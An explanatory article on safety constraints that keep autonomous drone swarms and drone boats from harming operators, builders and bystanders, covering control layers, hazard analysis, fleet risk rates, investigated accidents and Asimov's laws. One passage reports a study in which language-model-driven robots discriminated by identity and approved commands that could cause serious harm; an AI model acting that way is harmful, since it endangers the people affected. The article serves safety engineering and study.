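# Safety constraints that keep autonomous drone swarms from harming their operators and builders

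## Drone swarms and the people who work near them

A drone swarm is a group of unmanned vehicles that share information, divide a task among themselves and operate without a pilot for each vehicle. Most swarms consist of small aircraft, but *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) also covers fleets that operate on land, on water or underwater, and fleets that combine these. Swarms suit jobs where many cheap machines can cover ground quickly, such as searching for a missing person or mapping a wildfire. The drones have fast propellers and a good deal of momentum, and the people most often within reach are those who launch, supervise, program and repair them. A safety constraint is a condition that the fleet must satisfy even when violating it would improve task performance, such as keeping a minimum distance from any person.

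People use the word "swarm" loosely, often with little idea of what present machines can do, according to RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from a London defence institute. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, describes a swarm as three to thousands of drones that cooperate with little human attention, and counts preprogrammed flight paths as one way of controlling them. That description includes light shows. A narrower meaning is more useful for safety. In a swarm proper, each drone's path depends on what the others report during the mission, so nobody can list the paths beforehand. This excludes light shows, because every motion is planned in advance and an engineer can check every path before takeoff. It also excludes the more than 100 Shahed drones that Iran sent towards Tel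 Aviv in one attack. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, those drones could not adjust their course to events, since that model generally cannot send information back or receive a new route.

The drones share data in a loop, which *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) breaks into four steps. Each drone reads its sensors to find its own position and velocity, exchanges these with the other drones, computes its distance and relative speed to them, and derives its next command from those differences and its goals.

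A central program can assign a swarm's tasks, or the drones can divide them among themselves. In the fleet studied in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), a central program called the dispatcher could pick vehicles that had the right equipment and were close to the target. The search-and-rescue design in *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) has no central dispatcher. Its drones bid for tasks in an auction, including some that the swarm discovers during the mission, so an operator may see a drone set off on a task that no human ordered.

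Drone swarms do without a pilot for each vehicle mostly because human attention is limited. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) cites research on supervisory control showing that the number of robots one person can handle depends on how long a robot can go without attention compared with how long it takes to attend to it. If a drone can fly alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can keep about six in the air, so a fleet of twenty needs either more people or more autonomy. The military has chosen more autonomy. *GURU* (2026) describes a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or GPS.

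### The layers of control

A command passes down through several layers before a propeller changes speed. The lowest layer is motor control, in which a small circuit for each motor adjusts the current many times a second to bring the propeller to the commanded speed. The circuit has no data on where the aircraft is or who is standing nearby.

The flight controller above it compares the aircraft's measured tilt, velocity and position with the commanded values and works out how fast each propeller should turn. A quadcopter, a drone with four propellers, moves sideways by tilting. *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) explains that the tilt converts some lift into thrust. If the aircraft holds its height, the angle alone sets how hard it accelerates or brakes. According to *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), early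 drone research dealt mainly with this layer, which keeps the aircraft stable, on its trajectory and steady in a disturbance.

The swarm planner assigns each vehicle its tasks and route, and designers often split it into two layers. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes a search-and-rescue system in which each drone has a local planner and a global planner coordinates actions that involve several drones. When a drone's camera picks up a possible clue, its local planner can ignore it, change that drone's own behaviour, request help from the swarm or defer to a human. In *LAEI* (2026), another layered design, obstacle avoidance runs on board each aircraft, and a mission-level supervisor reassigns targets and sends recovery signals.

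The human command station is at the top. For a single drone, it is the interface a pilot uses to control the flight path. For a swarm, the commands are broader. The commander in the study by Adams and colleagues wore a virtual-reality headset, loaded a mission plan, released its phases one at a time and issued "tactics" such as surveying a building. The commander could still order a single vehicle to stop or return. Saffre and colleagues describe two other methods: piloting one leader that the other drones arrange themselves around, and painting an area on a digital map for the swarm to patrol.

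The layers matter to safety because the faster ones have less information about people. The motor circuit reacts almost at once but has no information about people. The human may know that a colleague has just walked onto the launch pad, but needs seconds and a working radio link to act. The vehicles in the Adams study communicated over a mobile-phone network, needed line of sight to its base station, and periodically lost contact. A limit that exists only at the command station cannot constrain a vehicle that has lost contact. Engineers therefore also put protective software on the vehicle, between the planner and the flight controller. This can be a safety filter, which corrects dangerous commands, or a monitor, which can take control from the planner.

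### Operators, builders and bystanders

An operator is a person who launches, tasks, supervises, tows or recovers the vehicles. A builder designs, programs, tests or maintains them. A bystander has no part in the work and may not know it is happening. "Protected party" covers everyone the constraints are meant to keep from harm, which means operators, builders, bystanders and anyone else the designers name.

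These people work at varying distances from the machines during the day. A programmer at a desk is in no danger, though the code may later steer an aircraft past somebody's head. During a bench test, the same programmer may be within arm's reach of a motor that starts unexpectedly. At launch, operators set out the vehicles and connect the batteries. An uncrewed boat's engine could restart while someone is towing it home. During recovery, aircraft descend towards the people who collect them, and during repairs, people handle the propellers.

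The DARPA field exercise of November 2021 that Adams and colleagues describe is a fair example of how people work around a drone swarm. The commander, who had the most authority over the swarm, was in the safest place, on the second floor of a cinder-block building, and could hear the aircraft take off but not see them. Other team members worked outside and depended on walkie-talkies. They served as safety spotters, handled the vehicles and swapped batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes, on shifts of up to three and a half hours. At one point the scenario required a person to walk through the launch zone with a Bluetooth device to reactivate aircraft that the exercise had "neutralized", and the team made that person wait until many aircraft had landed.

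Operators and builders are often the same people. Both commanders in that exercise were core developers of the system, and the commander who was off shift often helped to lay out the vehicles. A constraint that protects only "the operator" would therefore not protect the same person while they work on the vehicles off shift.

eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), the US rules for civil drones under 55 pounds (25 kg), forbids flight over people, with a few exceptions, including anyone "directly participating" in the operation. The pilot must instead make sure participants are briefed on the emergency procedures, their own roles and the potential hazards. The ban therefore protects passers-by but not the crew, presumably on the assumption that people who know the danger can look after themselves. That assumption is reasonable for one drone but much less so for twenty.

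### An example fleet

One invented fleet will serve for illustration. It has these properties:

| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Vehicles | 20 quadcopters of 5 kg each |
| Top speed | 15 m/s (about 34 mph) |
| Braking | 5 m/s² |
| Reaction delay | 0.5 s between a hazard appearing and braking |
| Crew | two operators and one technician, who counts as a builder |
| Others nearby | passers-by whom nobody has warned |

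These numbers don't come from a real product, and a real fleet would need its own measurements. They are at least physically realistic. For example, a quadcopter braking at 5 m/s² while holding its height tilts back by about 27 degrees. At 5 kg each, the aircraft fall under Part 107 if they fly in the United States as civil drones. That rule allows one person to pilot only one aircraft at a time, so two operators would need a waiver to fly more than two of the twenty. GAO notes the same requirement for swarms in general.

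To keep the fleet flying continuously for an hour, the technician has to change 60 batteries, or one a minute, while working close to propellers. This assumes each battery lasts 20 minutes, the longest battery life in the DARPA exercise.

### Objectives, penalties and constraints

Suppose one of the twenty aircraft has to reach the far side of the site. The direct route takes 60 seconds and passes 4 metres from the technician. A detour takes 75 seconds and keeps well clear.

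An objective is the quantity that the planner minimizes or maximizes. If the objective is travel time alone, the planner picks the direct route.

A penalty is an amount the designer adds to a route's score for something unwanted, and the planner picks the route with the lowest score. Suppose passing within 10 metres of a person adds 20 seconds. The direct route now scores 80 and the detour 75, so the planner picks the detour. But on a windy day the detour may take 90 seconds, and the planner will then pick the direct route and endanger the technician.

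A safety constraint rules out a route regardless of how much time it would save. If $T$ is travel time and $d$ is the smallest distance to any person, the planner must minimise $T$ subject to $d \ge 10$ metres, so it cannot choose the direct route if that route passes closer than 10 metres to someone.

Many swarm programs treat collision avoidance as one weighted goal among several. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* describes control algorithms that balance three goals: reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and holding formation. Engineers tune the weights between them. This can work well for years, and in ordinary conditions a heavy enough weight on avoiding collisions behaves much like a constraint, but it may fail in conditions that nobody considered when choosing the weight. Constraints, however, are sometimes impossible to satisfy. If the technician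 steps to within 10 metres of an aircraft that is already landing, the aircraft has no permitted route, so the designers must have decided beforehand what it does then.

Constraints also differ in where their numbers come from.

- **Fixed:** people write the rule before deployment and it stays the same in use. "Never come within 10 metres of a person" is one.
- **Learned:** the form or boundary of the rule comes from data. Engineers might record several hundred emergency stops in different winds, fit a curve to the stopping distances, and have the fleet keep whatever distance the curve gives.
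- **Adaptive:** a parameter of the rule changes during operation. The 10 metres might grow to 15 when the aircraft's estimate of its own position becomes less certain, and shrink again afterwards.

A constraint can be learned, adaptive, or both. A curve that engineers fit once and then freeze is learned but not adaptive. A hand-written formula can adapt without learning, for example by widening the gap when GPS reception is poor. The mission-level supervisor in *LAEI* already recommends new parameters to aircraft in flight, but it does so to guide the mission.

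A fixed rule is easy to understand but may not protect anyone. Part 107 limits speed to 100 miles per hour and height, in most cases, to 400 feet. The example fleet's top speed is about a third of the speed limit, so the aircraft could fly at full speed at the technician's head height without breaking either limit.

### What cooperation adds

Drones that cooperate raise problems that a single drone does not, beginning with shared software. If twenty drones run the same program, they all have the same bugs. Suppose that each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that two particular drones both fail is one in a million. But if the cause is a bug triggered by a shared condition, such as a corrupted map, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all twenty fail together. Shared settings create the same risk. In a simulated swarm of 37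 drones described by Saffre and colleagues, the operator changes the whole formation by broadcasting new values for speed, acceleration and separation, so one mistyped number reaches every drone. Saffre and colleagues warn that some combinations of speed and acceleration could raise the risk of collision beyond an acceptable level.

Cooperation also means that a move that is safe for one drone can endanger another. Saffre and colleagues describe two drones that hover 100 metres apart and must keep 50 metres between them. They fly towards each other at 10 m/s each and begin to brake when they are 50 metres apart. At 5 m/s², each takes two seconds and 10 metres to stop, which leaves them only 30 metres apart. They then back away, overshoot to 70 metres, and keep swinging between the two distances, although neither has malfunctioned. Doubling the braking narrows the swing to between 40 and 60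 metres, and braking earlier would prevent the swing. The calculation is easy for two drones on a line, but Saffre and colleagues consider it almost impossible for dozens that react to one another in three dimensions. If a technician is standing 15 metres behind one of the drones, it may back towards that person while correctly moving away from its neighbour.

Julie Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier studies a person's workload rose with the number of ground robots they supervised, and that performance often fell as a result. The best evidence on the other side is her own team's study, which classified the commander as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 workload estimates. At one estimate every five seconds, that is roughly half an hour out of 17. The commanders completed their missions, but there were only two of them, and both had worked on the system for four years. The team also had to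 estimate the visual part of the workload from a model because no eye tracker fitted under the headset. On the main measurement days, 81 to 93 of the vehicles were real and the rest were simulated. The study measured whether a person could run the mission, but not whether that person would have noticed one aircraft drifting towards a colleague with a battery in hand. The team had posted spotters outside to watch for that.

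US rules are still based on somebody being able to see each aircraft throughout its flight. Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration until 7 December 2026 to issue a final rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Shortly before that date, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the rule was still under government review.

Swarm designers have mostly stopped expecting the operator to approve each action. Saffre and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators performed better when the automation acted by default and they could veto its actions. A veto protects a nearby technician only if the operator uses it in time. At 15 m/s an aircraft covers 30 metres in two seconds, and an operator watching the other nineteen aircraft in a swarm of twenty could easily need longer than that to find it on the screen.

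## Finding the ways a fleet can hurt its own people

Hazard analysis means working out how a system could harm someone before it does. For a drone swarm, engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a cut hand or a death. For each loss, they ask what state a vehicle would have to be in to cause it, and which command, human act or fault could put the vehicle in that state. They then grade its severity and set the highest rate of occurrence they will accept. Each line of the analysis becomes a safety constraint for software or people to enforce.

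Here are three lines for the example fleet. The rates are invented, and a real team would have to justify its own to a regulator and to the people at risk.

| Loss | Vehicle state | Possible cause | Severity | Highest rate per hour of fleet operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller cuts the technician's hand | Motor turns while someone handles the aircraft | Start command goes to the wrong aircraft | Serious injury | 10⁻⁶ (one in a million hours) |
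| Aircraft flies into an operator | Aircraft comes within 10 m of a person | Planner picks the short route | Death | 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million hours) |
| Aircraft falls on a passer-by | Aircraft loses thrust above someone | Motor arm folds | Death | 10⁻⁷ |

### How hard a drone hits

At about 4:23 a.m. on 1 June 2026, a police drone fell onto a residential street in West Bridgford, near Nottingham. UKNIP (2026), a British news site, reported the findings of the AAIB, the UK's air accident investigator. One of the drone's folding motor arms had come loose in flight because its locking collar was not engaged. The drone weighed 7.2 kg and was falling at 3,740 feet per minute, or 19 m/s, when it was still about 250 feet up. Its kinetic energy at that point was

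$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 7.2 \times 19^2 \approx 1{,}300 \text{ joules.}$$

The investigators thought the drone might have sped up further before it hit the road. It fell from about 380 feet, so its impact energy could not have exceeded about 8,200 joules, and air resistance would have kept it well below that. Nobody was hurt, but the AAIB thought a person in the drone's path would probably have died.

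An aircraft from the example fleet would carry about 900 joules at the same falling speed, and about 560 in level flight at its top speed. Those energies are lower but can still be dangerous. A show drone weighing about 1 kg seriously injured a child in Orlando in 2024, so a cautious analyst would grade any fall onto a person as potentially fatal.

In West Bridgford, the controller displayed an instruction to land and check the motor arms, and nine seconds later it showed a propulsion error. To land from 380 feet in that time, the pilot would have had to bring the drone down at about 13 m/s, which is too fast for a safe landing. The only good time to catch the fault was before takeoff, but the police checklist did not require the pilot to recheck the arms before every flight. AAIB's *DJI Matrice M300* (2022) had already described a crash of the same model in which the same arm folded, and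 noted earlier reports of the problem.

### Rates for a whole fleet

Engineers often state a crash rate per drone, but the crew works near the whole fleet. Suppose that each drone crashes at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour of flight. With twenty in the air, the rate is

$$20 \times 10^{-7} = 2 \times 10^{-6} \text{ crashes per hour,}$$

or one crash in every 500,000 hours of fleet operation.

This average holds whether the drones fail separately or together, but the accidents would be very different. If every crash came from a shared bug, there would be one accident in ten million hours, and all twenty aircraft would fall at once. A technician might be able to step out of the way of one falling drone, but would have more trouble avoiding twenty.

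The injury rate is the crash rate multiplied by the chance that a crash hits somebody. Over an empty field, that chance might be 1 in 50, which gives 4 × 10⁻⁸ injuries per hour and meets the limit in the table. During recovery, when aircraft descend towards the people collecting them, it might be 1 in 4. The injury rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, five times the limit, even though the crash rate is the same.

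Some hazards don't depend on flying hours. The example fleet's technician changes 60 batteries an hour. If there is a one-in-a-million chance at each change that a motor starts and cuts the technician, the rate is 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is 30 times the crash rate of the whole fleet and 60 times the limit in the table. To meet the limit, the chance would have to be about one in 60 million per change, and it would be hard to show that any software was that reliable. A more believable safeguard is a switch that physically disconnects the motors until the technician has stepped back.

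A crash rate as low as 10⁻⁷ per hour is also hard to check against experience. Police forces in England and Wales made 82,624 drone flights in the year to May 2026, according to UKNIP. Even at half an hour each, those flights total about 41,000 hours, and a drone with that crash rate would be expected to crash once in ten million hours.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The oldest methods of hazard analysis look for failures. In a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineer asks how each part could fail and traces the effects up through the system. A fault tree starts with an accident and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the engineer knows how often each part fails, they can also use the tree to calculate how often the accident would happen. These methods suit failures such as a motor arm folding, but they are weaker at finding cases where someone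 gets hurt even though every part does what its designers intended.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a problem of control. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including the people, with the commands going down and the information coming back. The analyst then takes each command and asks when it would be dangerous:

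- if nobody gives it,
- if somebody gives it in the wrong situation,
- if it comes too early, too late or out of order,
- if it stops too soon or lasts too long.

Problems with the command that switches a drone boat to autonomous control can be dangerous even when no part is broken. If the command never comes, a boat that the crew has released at sea will drift. If it comes during a tow, the boat may pull against the people towing it. If autonomy stays on too long, the boat may drive off as a recovery crew reaches for it. For each dangerous case, the analyst then asks how it could happen, and in particular what the sender believed about the boat at that moment.

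STPA produces no rates, so it cannot show whether the example fleet meets a limit of 10⁻⁷. It can also miss hazards involving anything left out of the diagram. An analyst who drew only the operator, the radio and the boat would miss the dangers of towing, because the diagram would have no towboat. The two approaches complement each other, so a team with time for both should use both.

### Channel Islands Harbor, 23 June 2025

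Support boats were towing a group of US Navy drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a test. The fullest account is in Manson (2026), in *Project Maven*, a book about the Pentagon's use of AI. A blog post, Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), reproduces the passage. It gives this sequence:

1. The drone boats left under tow with their engines in neutral and autonomy off. The plan was to switch on autonomy only when they were well out to sea.
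2. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a message that disabled the safety lock on its autonomy mode.
3. The autonomy mode came on. Its software required the boat to stay 80 metres from every other object.
4. The boat lurched forward, still tied to the towboat. It sped up and slowed down by turns and swung across in front of the towboat, which capsized and threw its captain into the water.
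5. The drone boat turned and came back fast towards the towboat.
6. The captain of another towboat put his own vessel between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat pulled him out.

The whole episode took three minutes. The Navy put the capsizing at about 3:28 p.m., so the rescue probably came at about 3:31.

In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the drone's engine, and that the drone had then accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. The statement did not mention autonomy or a distance rule, and the Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the command came from a human or a technical malfunction. Reuters later cited a person with direct knowledge who blamed both human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication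 between the drone's onboard systems and the external autonomy software.

These accounts are compatible, but the book is the only source for the 80-metre rule. The book also doesn't explain how autonomy mode turned on. Disabling a lock only makes it possible to enter the mode, and the passage says just that it had "somehow" turned on. The rule also doesn't explain why the boat came back, since software that was keeping its distance should have steered away from the capsized towboat.

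If the book is right about the rule, the drone could not have satisfied it. A tow line in a harbour is almost certainly shorter than 80 metres, so the drone was too close to the towboat from the moment autonomy came on, and the line kept it from moving far enough away. Driving forward would have been the correct response for a free boat, but the towed drone dragged the towboat along with it. A failure-based analysis could easily have missed this hazard because the distance rule was working.

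The boats' makers or operators later added a physical button to block accidental commands like the one given on the dock. They also made the boats display their current mode prominently, which would warn a towboat captain that something was wrong. The captain had no way to take control of the drone, and neither change would have let him stop it. The distance rule also needed an exception for a boat under tow.

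### Boats that stop

A few weeks later, in July 2025, a drone boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit it from the side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes videos obtained by Reuters, in which the first boat is drifting and the second appears to continue on its course after the impact. The published accounts do not explain why the second boat failed to avoid the first. Neither boat had anyone on board, but a technician aboard the stalled boat to repair it would have been in the second boat's path.

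Drone boats running software from the defence company Anduril had also failed in a Navy exercise in May 2025. Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, which quotes a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes military personnel working through the night, until 9 a.m., to tow them in. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that unless the software was corrected and vetted immediately, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life." The Navy said the exercise was handled safely.

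Stopping is often the right response when a boat's software malfunctions, but a stopped boat is an obstacle to the rest of the fleet, and somebody has to fetch it. The May failure put tired people next to faulty machines in the dark. A hazard analysis that ends when the boat stops leaves out the risks to the people who recover it.

### Drones that fall on crowds

Drone light shows provide the best public record of what happens when hundreds of small aircraft fly near people, although they are not swarms in the narrow sense. Investigators have studied several of their accidents in detail.

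The largest loss was in Melbourne on 14 July 2023, when 427 of 500 drones ended up in the harbour. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, found that the wind in the show area was more than twice the drones' published limit of 8 m/s. The pilot had measured the wind only at ground level. The control station displayed the wind speed at the aircraft, but the pilot didn't know that, and the software had no wind-speed alarm.

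The drones could not detect one another and relied on accurate position and timing to stay about 1.5 metres apart. Fifteen seconds after the first takeoff, 45 of them were reporting errors, and over the next half-minute another 78 were out of position, bringing the total to nearly a quarter of the fleet. The program then sent the drones towards the show area anyway.

The pilot's first order to hold position failed because he had not selected any aircraft. His second order worked, about 70 seconds after the first errors. Less than a minute later, the control station began to lose contact with almost 400 drones. By then, some of these drones were holding position, some were trying to return to the launch site and others were landing where they were.

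The launch sequence had no rule to stop it when too many drones were out of position. The operator has since added several points at which the crew must decide whether to continue, and now sends up single drones to test the wind. The ATSB also found pressures that a launch rule would not remove. The client wanted to know whether the show would go ahead, visitors kept interrupting the pilot, and a late change to avoid a boat's mast took the show above its approved height of 120 metres.

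In Orlando on 21 December 2024, a falling drone hit a child in the face and chest. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the crew never sent the drones the file with their final flight paths. The show was also rotated by 7 degrees, which brought the virtual fence too close to the audience. At 100 metres from the centre, that rotation moves a drone about 12 metres sideways. The fence was set to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre, which reduced the safety area further.

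After the collisions, the Orlando pilot let the remaining drones finish the show because he judged that pausing it and recovering them would be more dangerous for the audience. The NTSB has not said whether he was right, but those drones landed without further trouble.

A virtual fence can create its own hazard by shutting off a drone's motors in flight. In Durham, England, in March 2025, one of 540 drones climbed out of formation to 196 metres. AAIB (2025) reported that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's estimate of its height. Its software calculated that it was descending and applied thrust to climb. When the drone crossed the fence, its motors cut out automatically, as designed. The crew had kept a 60-metre-wide strip around the flight area clear of people, but the drone landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond that strip. Cutting the motors ensures that a drone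 comes down but does not control where it lands, and the drone can drift farther when it falls from a greater height.

A failure of this kind happened on 25 May 2026 at a Sydney show with about 1,000 drones. Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) reports that 83 fell into the water and six came down on a nearby boardwalk. Skymagic, the operator, said the radio environment changed unexpectedly after takeoff and made some drones' positions less accurate. Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* reports that the organisers suspended the drone shows, then cancelled the rest while Skymagic was still investigating.

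Witnesses and organisers disagree about how close the Sydney drones came to people. A festival spokeswoman quoted in 1News' *Drone show fail at Sydney light spectacular brings safety risk* (2026) said none had landed outside the exclusion zone. A witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour* said one fell within metres of people in their group. Both accounts could be true if the group stood at the edge of the zone.

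Two engineers from Queensland University of Technology noted in ScienceAlert that safety procedures had activated and nobody was hurt. That is a fair point about the show as a whole, but the six drones that came down on the boardwalk hurt nobody partly because nobody was standing underneath.

### Tests with the safety features off

Builders sometimes have to switch off a protection to test something else. On 7 August 2024, a 16-foot autonomous boat ran into a rowing boat on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. The rower jumped into the water just before the impact, which destroyed the rowing boat. Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull* reprints the US Coast Guard's findings. The test required the crew to disable the collision-avoidance system, and people on a nearby boat were supposed to keep watch instead. There were fewer of them than planned,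 and they were not paying attention or following the proposed location and procedures.

With collision avoidance off, the observers were the only protection left. The Coast Guard's findings include nonbinding recommendations that companies consider a minimum number of observers, notify the local Coast Guard before and after each test, and explain how they will manage the risk when they deactivate a safety feature.

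In June 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard issued broader guidance, *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026), which instructs port officials to assess how unmanned vessels could fail and whom that could hurt. Where warranted, officials are to restrict operations until they have completed the assessment. They may ask about control modes, collision-avoidance sensors and what happens when communications fail. The guidance sets no separate conditions for tests with a safety feature switched off. It also excludes vessels that a government owns and uses for non-commercial purposes, so it would not cover the Navy's tests in California.

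### Sorting the accidents by cause

Wrong mode, wrong rule, lost link, human slip and mechanical fault are useful categories for these accidents, but most accidents fit more than one.

| Accident | What went wrong first | What made it dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, August 2024 | Wrong mode: collision avoidance off | Human slip: inattentive observers |
| Channel Islands Harbor, June 2025 | Human slip: lock disabled | Wrong mode, then wrong rule |
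| California collision, July 2025 | Software fault: boat stalled | Second boat did not avoid it |
| Melbourne, 2023 | Human slip: wind reading missed | No rule to halt the launch; lost link |
| Orlando, 2024 | Human slip: file not sent | Show rotated, fence set wrongly |
| Durham, 2025 | Mechanical fault: vibration, possibly from a worn motor | Wrong rule: motors cut at any height |
| Sydney, 2026 | Position errors, according to the operator | Drones came down on a boardwalk |
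| West Bridgford, 2026 | Human slip: arm not locked | Mechanical fault: arm folded |

The May 2025 exercise is missing because there is too little public information about why the boats failed. The Sydney case fits none of the five headings well, since a drone can keep its radio link and still lose track of its position.

Four of the eight cases began with a human slip, and all four happened before the vehicles had started their task, during setup, launch or towing. That suggests examining those stages most carefully, when operators and builders are also closest to the machines. The cases are weak evidence of how often each cause occurs, because they all drew an investigation or a reporter, and a workshop accident such as a technician cutting a finger on a propeller seldom does.

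## Deciding who is protected and recognising them

A distance rule can cover everyone, or only people its designers have named, such as the crew. The designers must also decide whom to put at risk when every option endangers someone, and how an aircraft will detect people.

The example fleet's 10-metre rule covers everyone, but the technician has to handle an aircraft once a minute, so the rule needs an exception. The designers could exempt the technician, as Part 107 exempts participants. Or they could suspend the rule for any aircraft whose motors are physically disconnected, so that anyone may approach it. The technician can then work without losing any protection, and the fleet doesn't need to identify the technician.

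### Special rules for the crew

Operators and builders spend far more time near the aircraft than anyone else, which is the best argument for giving them special treatment. The hazard table for the example fleet allows one fatal collision with an operator in ten million hours. If one operator carried all of that risk and worked 1,000 hours a year, their chance of dying would be 1 in 10,000 each year. Under the same hourly limit, a passer-by who crosses the site in one minute would have about a 1 in 600 million chance of dying. Because longer exposure gives the crew a much higher personal risk, a designer could reasonably set a stricter hourly limit for them.

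The crew must also be able to intervene. If an aircraft knocks down the operator, the operator can't stop the rest of the swarm, so protecting the operator protects everyone nearby. But this only shows that somebody must always be able to take control, and a second operator standing elsewhere would also meet that need.

One argument against giving the crew special protection is that they know the hazards and chose the work, while bystanders never agreed to any risk. The philosopher Tom Sorell, in Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* (2017), argues that a care robot should let a competent elderly person take a steep walk despite the danger of a fall. The same respect for choice would let a technician work beside propellers, but a technician can't accept risks on a stranger's behalf. The crew's consent can justify only a somewhat higher risk to them, because someone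 who refuses to stand near the aircraft may lose the job.

If the fleet has to avoid harming only the people on a list of names, whoever controls the list also decides whom the fleet may harm. In *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, Singer (2009) recalls a story in which robots obey a rule against harming humans but commit genocide because they recognise only one group as human. Someone could also steal a badge that marks its wearer as protected, or an owner could keep the list secret so that people left off it can't object.

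The owner of a list of protected people could make forgery and theft much harder by signing the list cryptographically, making its entries expire each day and letting an outside auditor read it. These measures would not stop the owner from signing an unjust list. If the rule protects everyone, stealing a badge gives the thief no extra protection.

Giving software people's identities can also distort its decisions. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* describes tests of robots that ran on language models and could access details such as a person's gender, nationality or religion. Every model tested was prone to discrimination and approved at least one command that could have caused serious harm. Software that receives only people's positions can't discriminate in that way, although a drone's camera may still detect some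 people less reliably than others.

If the drones protect everyone, anyone can hold up the fleet by walking towards it, and an intruder could delay a search for a missing person this way. The remedy is to send someone to talk to the intruder, since a smaller safety distance would also endanger people who had wandered in by mistake. It is sensible to give everybody the same minimum level of protection, with extra measures for the crew because of their greater exposure.

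### Asimov's three laws on a swarm

The best-known attempt to protect everyone comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov introduced three laws of robotics in his short story *Runaround* in 1942. In paraphrase, they are:

1. A robot must not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

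The First Law sets no threshold for "harm". *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) points out that a literal reading would forbid a car from braking suddenly even to avoid a collision, because braking can cause whiplash. Every takeoff by the example fleet carries some risk to somebody, so a literal reading would ground the fleet. The rates in the hazard table avoid this problem.

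If the fleet is searching for a lost hiker, however, grounding it would break the inaction clause. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a household example in which a robot may allow harm either by letting its owner walk into traffic or by keeping the owner indoors. Asimov tried removing the clause, but Cal Poly's *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008) objects that a robot could then start an automatic firing sequence and keep firing as a noncombatant walked into the line of fire. Similarly, an aircraft in the example fleet might begin to descend onto an empty pad and have no duty to stop when the technician stepped underneath. A minimum distance handles this case better because it applies whether the aircraft or the person closes the gap.

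The Second Law doesn't determine which operator an aircraft should obey when two disagree. If one orders it to land and the other orders it to hold, both are human and neither order necessarily injures anyone. Roger Clarke's extended laws of 1994, which the Cal Poly report reprints, add a duty to obey higher-ranking robots. That would suit a swarm with a leader, but a faulty leader could misdirect the others, and the duty doesn't rank the two operators. Singer adds that nobody wants a military robot that takes orders from any human, including an enemy. So a fleet needs a list of people who may command it, even if it doesn't need one of people to protect.

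Safety rules that each aircraft follows separately can also fail when aircraft act together. The Cal Poly report describes a hypothetical criminal who has one robot place dynamite, another attach the cord and a third light it, so that no robot recognises the harm. A similar failure could occur in a swarm without anyone intending it. If each aircraft must stay at least 10 metres from the technician, twenty of them could form a ring at exactly that distance, with gaps of about 3 metres. Each would obey its own rule, but the technician could not leave without coming closer than 10 metres to at least one of them. Some constraints must therefore apply to the fleet as a whole.

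### What engineers have made of the laws

Daniel Wilson, a roboticist whom Singer quotes, objected in 2009 that Asimov's laws were written in English and asked how anyone could program them. Researchers have since tried, usually by replacing "harm" with something a computer can evaluate. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a humanoid robot by Vanderelst and Winfield that predicted the results of its actions and gave large penalties to any that broke a law, with the largest penalty for breaking the First Law. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) used the laws as a test case for formal checking and counted a task as better under the First Law if it kept the human further from danger.

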